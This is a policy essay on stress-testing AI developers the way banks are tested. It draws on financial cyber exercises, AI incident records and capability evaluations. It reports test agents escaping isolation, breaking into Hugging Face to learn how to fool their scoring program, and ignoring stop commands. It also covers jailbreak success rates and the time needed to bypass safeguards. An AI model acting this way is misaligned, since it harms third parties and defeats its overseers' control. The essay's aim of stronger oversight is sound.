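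The network had made one recent paper the common input for supervisors in many countries, so a mistake in that paper could affect all their tests. Only a few groups measure the abilities of AI models, so a supervisor of AI developers could easily become just as dependent on one of them. Running each scenario with two rival estimates would at least show whether the choice of estimate changes the result.

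### Cyberattacks

No cyberattack has yet caused a financial crisis, so supervisors can't use the record to estimate how often one would or how much damage the crisis would do, even though attacks are common. Liz Oakes, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, cites over 200 nationally significant incidents in Britain in 2025, up from 89 in 2024.

The European Central Bank (ECB) avoided this problem in its 2024 test of 109 banks by telling them to assume that every preventive measure had failed and that an attacker had damaged the databases of their core systems. The banks had to explain how they would respond and recover. All of them answered a questionnaire and submitted evidence, and 28 also had to carry out a real recovery test and receive a visit from supervisors.

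The ECB concluded that banks generally had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them. It wanted banks to plan for a wider range of attacks, meet their own targets for recovery time, and properly assess their dependence on outside technology suppliers. It used the findings in its yearly review of each bank, but they did not automatically change capital requirements. The evidence is much stronger for the 28 banks than for the other 81, because a recovery that a bank describes on paper may not work in practice.

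A supervisor of AI developers could likewise assume that a model's filters have failed and measure how long the company takes to close the account of a customer who is misusing the model. The method is less useful for stolen weights. A bank can restore a damaged database from a clean copy, but a developer cannot take back weights that someone else has copied, so preventing the theft matters much more.

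British cyber tests are voluntary and exploratory. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, an overview of the series, describes a 2022 test whose scenario was a disruption that corrupted data in a retail payment system. Firms had planned other ways to send payments, but the test also showed the importance of limiting harm to customers when payments fail, for instance by giving them credit.

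After this test, the Financial Policy Committee changed its standard, which had expected firms to complete critical payments by the end of the day they were due. It accepted that, when data are corrupted, paying late can sometimes be safer than rushing payments that may be wrong. An AI developer could face a similar choice, since shutting down a model immediately might cut off a hospital that relies on it. An exploratory test is a good time to discover that a standard is wrong, because no firm has yet been failed under it.

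The 2024 test concerned wholesale services, which financial firms provide to one another. If an attack hits one firm, the others may disconnect from it to protect themselves, and too many disconnections could stop services that still work. The Bank of England therefore wants firms to decide whether to disconnect based on the actual risk. Its 2026 test involves the failure of a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power. Findings are due in summer 2027.

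### Geopolitical shocks

For its 2026 test of geopolitical risk, the ECB asked 110 banks to identify events that would reduce their common equity by at least 3 percentage points of risk-weighted assets. For a bank with $100 billion of such assets, that means a loss of at least $3 billion. Each bank chose its own events. One might choose a blockade that ruins the shipping companies it lends to, while another might choose sanctions that trap its money abroad.

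The ECB called this a reverse stress test, although a loss of 3 points would leave most large banks well above their minimum. Managers are less likely to dismiss the events as absurd when the exercise starts from a serious loss that falls short of collapse. Each bank can also look for the weaknesses in its own business.

The results are hard to compare, however. If two banks both lose 3 points, one in a minor trade dispute and the other in a world war, the first is clearly in more danger, but most pairs of stories will be harder to rank. A bank could also choose a far-fetched story to make itself look safe. Supervisors can reduce this problem by asking every bank how much it would lose in each of the events the others proposed.

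To copy the method, a supervisor of AI developers would need an equivalent of the 3 points, such as an outsider using a company's strongest model without permission for a week. Each company would then work out how this could happen to it.

### Frontier AI in tests of the financial system

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) describes three ways the cyber abilities of frontier AI might affect finance, depending on how quickly the models improve, how soon criminals and hostile states get access to them, and how fast firms fix weaknesses in their software.

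| Scenario | Assumptions | Consequences for finance |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | Attack abilities improve and spread slowly; defenders adapt quickly | The backlog of unfixed weaknesses stays stable, but constant updates strain firms |
| Alternative | Models improve but cannot reliably attack well-defended targets alone; large firms adapt better than small suppliers | A failure at a shared supplier disrupts several firms at once |
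| Worst case | Models improve rapidly; attackers get them through leaks or open-weight releases; firms adapt slowly | The backlog grows sharply, and attacks may disrupt payments, trading and settlement |

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The Bank of England cites evidence that these models may be only four to eight months behind the most advanced closed models, and that users can often remove their safeguards easily. It therefore expects limits on access to closed models to delay misuse more than prevent it.

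With no record of AI causing a financial crisis, the Bank relied on controlled tests and early experience from software companies. The government's AI Security Institute had found that recent models could complete simulated attacks on small company networks, which no earlier model had managed. The networks had no active defenders, so the Bank does not treat these results as proof that a model could break into a well-protected bank. But it warns firms not to assume that the models' remaining limits will last.

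Software companies' experience provides some numbers for a hybrid scenario. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, around 20 times its normal rate, after AI models had made bugs much easier to find. The Bank of England expects firms to have to install software updates much more often in all three scenarios, and hurried updates can themselves cause failures. If a bank installs five urgent updates a month and each has a 1 per cent chance of causing an outage, it has a 5 per cent chance of at least one outage that month. With 20 times as many updates, the chance is 63 per cent. The 1 per cent is invented, but a bank could replace it with a figure from its own records.

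The European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, took a similar approach that month. Its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) includes an illustrative hypothetical scenario and analyses how AI shortens the time defenders have to react.

A computer model can assign losses to such a story, though the figures may mean very little. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) simulates an attack on a supplier of AI services that spreads through 60 suppliers and 220 banks, all invented. Average losses were about eight times larger when the attack began at one of the most critical suppliers than at a middling one, although the critical suppliers scored only about three times higher on criticality. Leytes, who works for a company that sells software to banks, concludes that dependence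 on a few AI suppliers is a first-order problem for financial stability. The simulation is weak evidence for that conclusion, which may well be true, because it assumes that critical suppliers serve more banks and that trouble spreads through those links. Leytes acknowledges that none of the figures is a forecast for a real institution.

The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cites recent incidents as evidence that AI agents are hard to control, both individually and when they interact. It describes cyber and operational risks as an increasingly prominent threat to financial stability.

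The Bank plans to include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 cyber and operational resilience test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test will examine how individual firms and the wider sector respond to the disruption and restore their services. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88 per cent of responding financial firms expected the cyber abilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. This figure measures firms' expectations, so the test should reveal more about whether they are ready.

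The slow timetable could be a problem. The Bank launched its 2026 test in April and will publish findings in summer 2027. On the same timetable, findings from a 2027 test would come out in summer 2028, when open-weight models might have matched or passed the closed models that inspired the scenario. Findings about how long a bank takes to rebuild its systems would still be useful, but conclusions that depend on what attackers can do with AI would need checking against newer models. The Bank could send firms urgent findings privately before it publishes the rest.

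Rehearsals are quicker. In October 2026 the financial industry simulated the failure of a global cloud provider. Business Quarter reports that another exercise, planned for December, would examine how the authorities coordinate if several incidents involving frontier AI happen at once. Also testing the authorities is sensible, because the failures during Hurricane Katrina were largely failures of government. Simultaneous incidents matter more with AI because attackers can use copies of the same model against many firms.

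A cyber test would not cover everything that AI could do to markets. Traders' AI agents might all sell at once in response to bad news, or investors might suddenly decide that AI companies are worth far less. The Bank's system-wide exploratory scenario suits such problems better because it examines how banks, investors and other firms affect one another. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that AI is one option for the next exercise and that the Bank had decided nothing by October. The current exercise, on private markets, already includes a fall in the value of AI companies and a setback to AI development.

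Supervisors have also begun to ask banks how they control their own AI systems. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based mostly on unnamed sources, describes American regulators asking banks how they limit, monitor and shut down AI agents. Supervisors in the euro area want banks to be able to switch AI systems off and restart them in a controlled way, and have found significant gaps at some firms. British supervisors are encouraging the largest banks to consider recovery systems that are entirely separate from their main technology. Separate recovery systems are expensive but, like a bank's capital, would help in many situations that nobody had tested for.

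AI developers have only a small part in these exercises. The Bank of England invites institutions it does not regulate to join its cyber tests as observers and advisers, so a developer could correct mistakes in a scenario. British law also allows the Treasury to designate important suppliers to the financial sector as critical third parties, which gives regulators some power over them. But the regulators would still be concerned with the services a developer provides to finance, and would have little reason to examine whether it could stop a customer from using its model against hospitals.

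This leaves a gap in the financial tests. If criminals use a commercial AI model to attack banks, the length of the attack depends partly on how quickly the developer notices and closes the criminals' accounts. The Bank of England can measure how long a bank takes to recover, but it would have to guess the developer's response time or accept the developer's own figure. A drill at the developer would let the Bank measure that response time.

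## What the AI incident record contains

The public record contains a few real response times for AI developers. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had broken into another company's computers. A supervisor would therefore now have some historical data. The record includes thousands of reports of smaller harms and a handful of serious events at the developers themselves, but no catastrophe. Very little of this can be used to estimate how often something happens, but some of it can supply magnitudes for a hybrid scenario.

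### Public databases

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which covers harms and near harms from AI systems in use. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 new entries for May to July 2026. Scams and impersonation make up the largest group, with 27 entries, followed by political influence with 25. Only 11 fall under AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, the group that matters most for stress testing a developer.

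The 148 newer entries are over a third more than the 109 added in the three months before, but this increase doesn't show that harm rose by as much. Atherton had been searching Balkan news sources for cases the database had missed, and at least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. Some entries also describe much older events, including an arrest in Maryland in 2021.

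Yearly totals have the same weakness. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that incidents in the database rose by 50 per cent year over year from 2022 to 2024, and that 2025 had passed the 2024 total by October. Turning these totals into a rate would require dividing them by how much people used AI, which also grew very quickly. If incidents rise by 50 per cent while use triples, each use has become half as likely to cause an incident. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that past totals also change as volunteers and staff add old cases.

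The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a much larger monitor. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which an AI system leads to harm, and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to harm. A news service scans over 150,000 articles a day, and language models flag those that describe an incident or a hazard. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

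One copy of the OECD's monitor from September 2026 gives a total of about 17,629 incidents and hazards. Another copy, whose newest item is two days later, gives about 17,048, so the total depends on when and where someone looks. The newest item in the first copy is a warning about AI by China's minister of state security, and the newest in the second is a study of how AI agents behave in a simulation. A news monitor can reasonably collect both, but counting them together with injuries and frauds produces a total with no clear meaning. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, is more careful and treats the data as a measure of media coverage.

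These databases also contain little about what happens inside a developer before it releases a model. Only 2 per cent of the incidents in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies entries from the AI Incident Database, happened before deployment. This doesn't mean that testing is safe, because the database is meant to collect harm from systems in use, and journalists rarely learn about a failed test unless the company tells them.

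A supervisor can still search the databases for incidents to base scenarios on. One entry from February 2026 describes an AI agent that reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, despite her commands to stop. The incident did little harm, but it suggests a good drill, in which staff promptly send the stop command and the agent ignores it.

### Misuse reports and reporting duties

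Developers publish their own reports on misuse. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported shutting down more than 40 networks of accounts since early 2024, many of them used for scams or covert propaganda. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000.

The misuse reports that AI companies publish are the best public source on what criminals try to do with the strongest models. They can't be used to measure how much misuse there is, because a company can only describe the accounts it caught. If next year's report contains twice as many cases, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have hired more investigators. A supervisor could ask how many accounts the investigators examined and how long each offender had been active before anyone noticed. Those figures would be a better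 guide to the company's defences than the number of bans.

California requires developers to report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York will require reports within 72 hours. Companies that sign the European Code of Practice have between two and 15 days, depending on the harm.

The definitions leave large gaps. California's law counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception occurs outside tests meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the breach of Hugging Face met that definition. A supervisor who wants to learn about near misses would need a broader rule, because a near miss by definition causes little harm.

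### The best-documented events

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The hackers, whom Anthropic believed to be working for the Chinese state, broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. The company noticed the campaign in mid-September and spent about ten days investigating it and closing accounts. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for anyone to check its account.

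The Hugging Face breach was different because nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents got out of an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems using weaknesses in those systems and login credentials that other people had left exposed online.

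The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of code and copied some private data. They went from one compromised process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. The main model was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release, and the breach did not affect OpenAI's customers.

OpenAI had several chances to stop it earlier.

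| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left each other messages on a shared software service during training, then reached the internet | An internal team noticed, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know how significant it was |
| 27 June | Probed the research network | Staff traced an alert to a cybersecurity test and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service, over which they had gained administrator control | Took it offline and repaired it; tests resumed on 7 July |
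| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–21 July | Gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | Stopped the tests after an alert, made the link to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed it the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on these signs. The company did miss them in May, but on 27 June its staff investigated, correctly identified the source and decided that it didn't matter. Better alarms would not have corrected that decision, but a drill could have examined it by giving the people on call the same alert and recording whether they stopped the test.

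Three outside researchers investigated the agents' behaviour, two from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks. They looked for ways to fool the program that scored their answers, and joined the attack mainly in the hope of learning how that program worked.

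OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents expected the scoring program to check how they had found each answer, but the company's version had no such check. Most of the agents already had an answer that the program would have accepted, so the attack did nothing for their scores. Few people writing a scenario in 2025 would have chosen that motive, and many readers would have found it silly.

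Nine days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to an Anadolu Agency report of July 2026. A malicious software package made by one model ran on 15 systems. The public learned of the earliest tests about three months or more after they took place. The two disclosures may have come close together because other companies check their own logs after an incident like OpenAI's. If so, a cluster of reports in one month would reflect when companies checked rather than an increase in how dangerous agents were.

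### Turning a near miss into a scenario

Insurers have a method for learning from events that could have been worse. *Reimagining history* (2017), which the insurance market Lloyd's produced with the risk-modelling company RMS, calls it downward counterfactual analysis. The analyst takes a real event, changes one circumstance for the worse and estimates the new outcome. *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis* (Woo, 2017) describes history as only one version of what might have happened.

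In July 2017 an Air Canada pilot approaching San Francisco mistook a taxiway for the runway. Four full planes were waiting on it. He pulled up 30 metres above the ground, and five seconds later he would have hit the third plane. Hurricane Ivan headed for New Orleans in September 2004, the same year that FEMA rehearsed a catastrophic storm in Louisiana, but it turned away. Forecasters at one point gave it a 25 per cent chance of striking the city as an extreme storm. An insurer who had calculated the losses from that strike would have had an estimate for something like Hurricane Katrina a year before it happened.

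People rarely do this work, partly because of outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how things turned out. People ask how they could have prevented a disaster, but most are glad to move on after a lucky escape.

Near misses also help with the problem of a clean record, because they happen more often than disasters:

Chance of disaster = chance of a near miss × chance that a near miss becomes a disaster

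Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, large pieces of foam had broken off during almost 10 per cent of the launches for which pictures existed. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of these foam losses would fatally damage the shuttle. About one flight in a hundred would then end in disaster, and the chance of at least one disaster in a hundred flights would be about 63 per cent. A supervisor could similarly ask AI developers how often agents reach the internet without permission, and then concentrate on what fraction of those cases could lead to a break-in.

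For some natural events, it is easy to calculate the chance that circumstances would have been different. In February 2013 a storm surge reached Boston at low tide, and Lloyd's puts the chance that it would have coincided with high tide at about one in six. Nobody can do a similar calculation for the behaviour of engineers or AI agents. RMS (2017) estimates that losses from WannaCry might have been ten times greater if the malware had spread before Microsoft released a fix, but this estimate doesn't measure how likely the earlier spread was.

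The Hugging Face breach involved several pieces of luck. The agents prepared a change to some of Hugging Face's private software, but nobody accepted or released it. Many of the agents' runs also ended together early on 12 July, and activity had fallen sharply by the end of the next day. METR could not establish why the runs ended, but OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack, since the first useful alert came a week later.

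The table works through what would have followed if those runs had continued, and keeps the rest of the story as close to the record as possible.

| Step | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first run commands on Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | Recorded |
| The attack fades | 13 July | Recorded |
| The runs continue | Until someone stops them | Changed circumstance |
| Hugging Face shuts the agents out | 16 July, when it announced the breach | Assumed |
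| Length of the attack | About five days, not two | Calculated |
| Attempts to alter Hugging Face's software | Five, not one | Assumed |
| Chance that any one attempt reaches users | 5% | Assumed |
| Chance that at least one reaches users | 23%, compared with 5% | Calculated |

The last figure depends on the assumptions above it, including that the attempts are independent. A 1 per cent chance for each attempt gives a total of 5 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance gives 67 per cent. The harm would also depend on what the altered software did. The agents' real change only tested whether they could send a signal out of Hugging Face's network, so a scenario in which the software damaged users' computers would need a further assumption.

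OpenAI could not have warned anyone in time, whether the chance of harm was 5 or 67 per cent. It did not link its agents to the breach until 20 July, four days after the attack in this version ends.

The alert on 19 July suggests a second scenario. The agents had triggered it through their activity in OpenAI's own systems, which was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Without that activity, the alert would not have gone off, and OpenAI might have had to wait to hear from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the address of an OpenAI service. A supervisor could present this scenario to every developer and ask which of its alarms would detect an agent that attacks only outsiders.

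The agents chose Hugging Face because they thought it held information about their tests. Replacing it with a hospital would therefore be plausible only if, say, the hospital shared a cloud provider with a company that held such information. Changing one circumstance at a time keeps a scenario close to the evidence, but even a careful analyst can't use this method to derive kinds of harm that have had no public near miss, such as an AI-assisted pandemic.

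### Comparing earlier scenarios with these events

Some earlier scenarios described deliberate misuse quite well. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Miles Brundage and colleagues expected AI to automate the skilled labour in cyberattacks, which would let attackers reach more targets. Anthropic described something close to this in its account of the espionage campaign, in which people made a few decisions and a model did the rest.

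Developers' safety frameworks did less well with the Hugging Face breach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria from established risk management. The best score was 34 per cent and the median was 18 per cent. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because they concentrated on categories chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Their measures against loss of control were also very underdeveloped, often only a list of research topics. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice.

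The frameworks covered cyberattacks, so the ability the agents used was no surprise, but they gave less attention to when the danger would arise. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 had two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. Models at both levels needed safeguards against severe harm before release, but only Critical models also needed them during development. The breach happened during development, with a model the company had no plans to release. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

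Others had already considered dangers inside AI companies. In April 2025 Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that a company's internal use of its best models could cause serious harm without outsiders knowing. Google DeepMind extended part of its framework to large internal deployments that September. California's law also requires frameworks to cover internal use. But using a model for research is different from testing it, so a company could set strict rules for its researchers and still protect its test environment less.

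The best-known public forecast is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues from April 2025. In it, a company keeps its strongest models for internal use, runs many cooperating copies, and discovers that they hack well and could evade detection if they escaped. All of that resembles the summer of 2026. But the story's turning points are a theft of weights by Chinese spies and a model that secretly works against its makers, while the real agents were trying to cheat on a test. Someone preparing for the story's events would have protected the weights and watched for betrayal, but might not have worried about impossible test questions.

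The document OpenAI released with its o1 model in September 2024 was much duller but came closer. It described a cybersecurity test in which the target computer had failed to start, so the model could not complete the task as intended. The model explored the test network, found a management service that someone had left open by mistake, and used it to get the answer. It did no harm. If the service had also led to the internet, the case would have combined an agent with an impossible task, a shared service and a way out, which is most of what happened in 2026.

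Hindsight affects this comparison too. Companies had recorded many odd test results by 2026, and people have written many stories about AI, so one of the stories was likely to resemble whatever happened. A fair test of scenario writers would also count the events they described that never occurred. Even so, a supervisor would probably learn more from a developer's own test logs than from published forecasts, because the logs contain near misses that outsiders don't know about, with details about the systems involved in each.

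### Who discloses, and who investigates

Most of the detailed cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, so other developers probably have them too. The public record may make careful companies look worse. Suppose five companies each have ten serious incidents a year. The most careful one detects eight and publishes them all, while each of the others publishes one. The careful company then accounts for eight of the 12 public incidents, although all five are equally dangerous.

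Some incidents also become public because the victim announces them. Hugging Face announced its breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. If agents damage only their developer's systems, no other company has a reason to announce anything, so the record probably contains too few of these cases.

The company involved also influences the investigation. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked the outside researchers to examine only 7 to 13 July. METR gives the start of the agreed period as 26 June, but almost every transcript its team read was from 7 July or later. The warning signs in May, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were outside the agreed scope. The public therefore has a fairly independent account of what the agents did, but must rely on OpenAI to explain why its staff did not stop them.

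METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Its candour is a good reason to trust the report, but what it admits is also a good reason not to leave such investigations to organisations that need a company's permission to return.

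METR now wants companies to log these incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious, or at least review the company's findings. Amodei's proposed embedded evaluators would also report incidents, according to The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late*. Either arrangement would improve the record, but the companies that volunteer are likely to be those that already disclose the most. A supervisor who can demand logs from every developer could count near misses the same way across companies and compare how long each company took to notice them.

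## Controlled tests of models as inputs to scenarios

Controlled tests of what a model can do, called capability evaluations, can provide evidence before an incident does, and sometimes before a company releases the model. A supervisor can use the results to set the size of a shock in a hybrid scenario, much as bank supervisors use past falls in house prices. For example, in a scenario where criminals use a model to attack 100 small clinics, the supervisor could use a test result to set the share of attacks that succeed.

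A test score differs from the fall in American house prices because testers choose the conditions that produce the score, whereas house prices fell in a real economy where lenders, buyers and the government were reacting to one another. To use the score to estimate the effect on clinics, the supervisor must also assume how many criminals will try to attack them, how well the clinics defend themselves and what a successful attack costs them.

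### Simulated network attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with deliberate weaknesses. In a range called The Last Ones, the model being tested starts with access to an imitation of a company's network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. A harder range, Cooling Tower, includes industrial control equipment.

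AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to finish The Last Ones. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. By May a newer version of the same model had done much better, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | Completed runs of The Last Ones | Completed runs of Cooling Tower |
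|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten runs give only a rough estimate. If each run has the same chance of success, three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent, and six in ten with a rate from 26 to 88 per cent. A supervisor applying the earlier Mythos result to 100 clinics with networks like the simulated one would have to allow for anything from 7 to 65 takeovers. AISI first announced a figure of 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), so a difference of one run means very little.

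The networks had no active defenders, which made the Bank of England cautious about such results. They also had no defensive software, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it is inside them.

Adding the missing defenders could greatly reduce the model's success rate. Suppose a defender has a 5 per cent chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps. The attack then has a 0.95³², or 19 per cent, chance of getting through every step, so a model that completes 60 per cent of undefended runs would complete about 12 per cent of defended ones. If the defender's chance at each step is 1 per cent, the model would complete 43 per cent, and if it is 10 per cent, only 2 per cent. The invented detection rate therefore affects the scenario more than the choice between a success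 rate of three in ten and one of six in ten.

Later tests give some idea of how well models avoid detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 100 per cent on simulated network attack tasks, up from 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion tasks, Astra scored 52 per cent and Sol 51 per cent. Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. A supervisor updating the clinic scenario for Astra would have good reason to assume more successful attacks on unprotected clinics, but little reason to assume that defenders would notice a smaller share of them.

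RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders. In RAND's experiments, one model built on progress that a different model had made against the same target. Drill organisers could use this finding by announcing, after staff cut off the attacker's account, that the attacker has continued with a rival company's model. They could then see whether anyone thinks to warn that company.

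These tests provide some evidence about agents that attack without instructions, but none of them measures how often criminals attack. In September 2026 AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The attack rate in a simulation depends heavily on how the testers set up the task, so a supervisor could use it to compare models but not to predict how many attacks will happen in a year.

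### A laboratory trial with novices

The network tests measure a model's ability but not its uplift, which is how much using the model increases a person's ability. Measuring uplift requires a comparison group of people who attempt the same work without AI, and these tests have none.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone across 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models with safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone. The tasks used a harmless virus and represented the main stages of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

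Only four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. If 6.6 per cent of novices succeed without AI, the interval implies that between fewer than two and about 17 in every 100 would succeed with it.

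Successes were so rare that the trial was too small to reliably detect an effect of AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its failure to find a significant difference is therefore only weak evidence that AI does not help.

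The other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of people with AI succeeded, against 55.3 per cent without it. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

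A supervisor could use 1.4 as a moderate uplift in a scenario and 2.6 as a high one, but should not treat 2.6 as the worst case. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results that way. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and the models date from mid-2025. A practised user with a newer model might gain much more, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with 2026 models. But the trial was easier than reality in one respect, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

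The trial also shows the risk of using written tests as a substitute. AISI finds that frontier models far surpass PhD-level experts on biology questions, but adds that knowledge alone is not enough to match the laboratory support an expert can give. In the trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A supervisor who set the uplift from question scores alone would probably have made the shock far too large for novices using 2025 models.

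Even a precise estimate of uplift would not measure how many people want to cause this kind of harm or how much harm they would do. If there were very few attempts, multiplying that number by 1.4 would still give a very small number.

### Tests of safeguards

Hong and colleagues studied models without safety filters. Most criminals would first have to get past a developer's safeguards, and testers can measure how hard that is.

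In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. Of 10,000 machine-written attempts to make a model give prohibited answers, 86 per cent succeeded without the filters and 4.4 per cent succeeded with them. Anthropic then invited the public to attack the filters, and four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels of the challenge.

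The time it takes to get past a safeguard is a better input to a scenario than either 4.4 per cent or four in 339. Neither figure should go straight into a scenario as the share of criminals who succeed, because criminals can keep trying, and one person who finds a method that works on many questions can share it. AISI, which has studied more than 30 frontier systems, compared two models released six months apart. Its experts took about ten minutes to find a general way past the earlier model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the later one.

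A supervisor can compare those seven hours with how long staff take, in a drill, to notice a customer who keeps trying to get past the filters. If they take two days, the safeguards will probably have failed before anyone looks, but if they take an hour, the same safeguards may be good enough because staff can close the account first. AISI's experts may be faster than most criminals, but a criminal can return with new accounts, so the supervisor should test several attempts in a row.

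Safeguard results can go out of date even if the model stays the same. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique for finding general ways past the best-defended systems, which could make seven hours of expert work much less of an obstacle. In a scenario about stolen weights, the developer's filters and account checks do not apply. AISI has also studied open-weight protein models whose developers removed dangerous material from the training data. That safeguard was effective, but further training by someone else might undo it.

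### How quickly test results age

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the task horizon, the best-known measure of how fast models improve. Testers estimate how long a skilled person needs for each task, then fit a curve that relates task length to a model's chance of completing the task. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve shows an even chance of success. In a January 2026 table, METR (2026) put this horizon at under 4 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

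If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, its growth between two tests is:

Growth = 2^(time between tests ÷ doubling time)

If models' time horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold (2³) between annual tests. METR estimates a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, which gives a factor of about 17.

An eightfold horizon does not mean eight times as much harm, or even eight times as many successful attacks. The fitted curve has roughly this form:

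Success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

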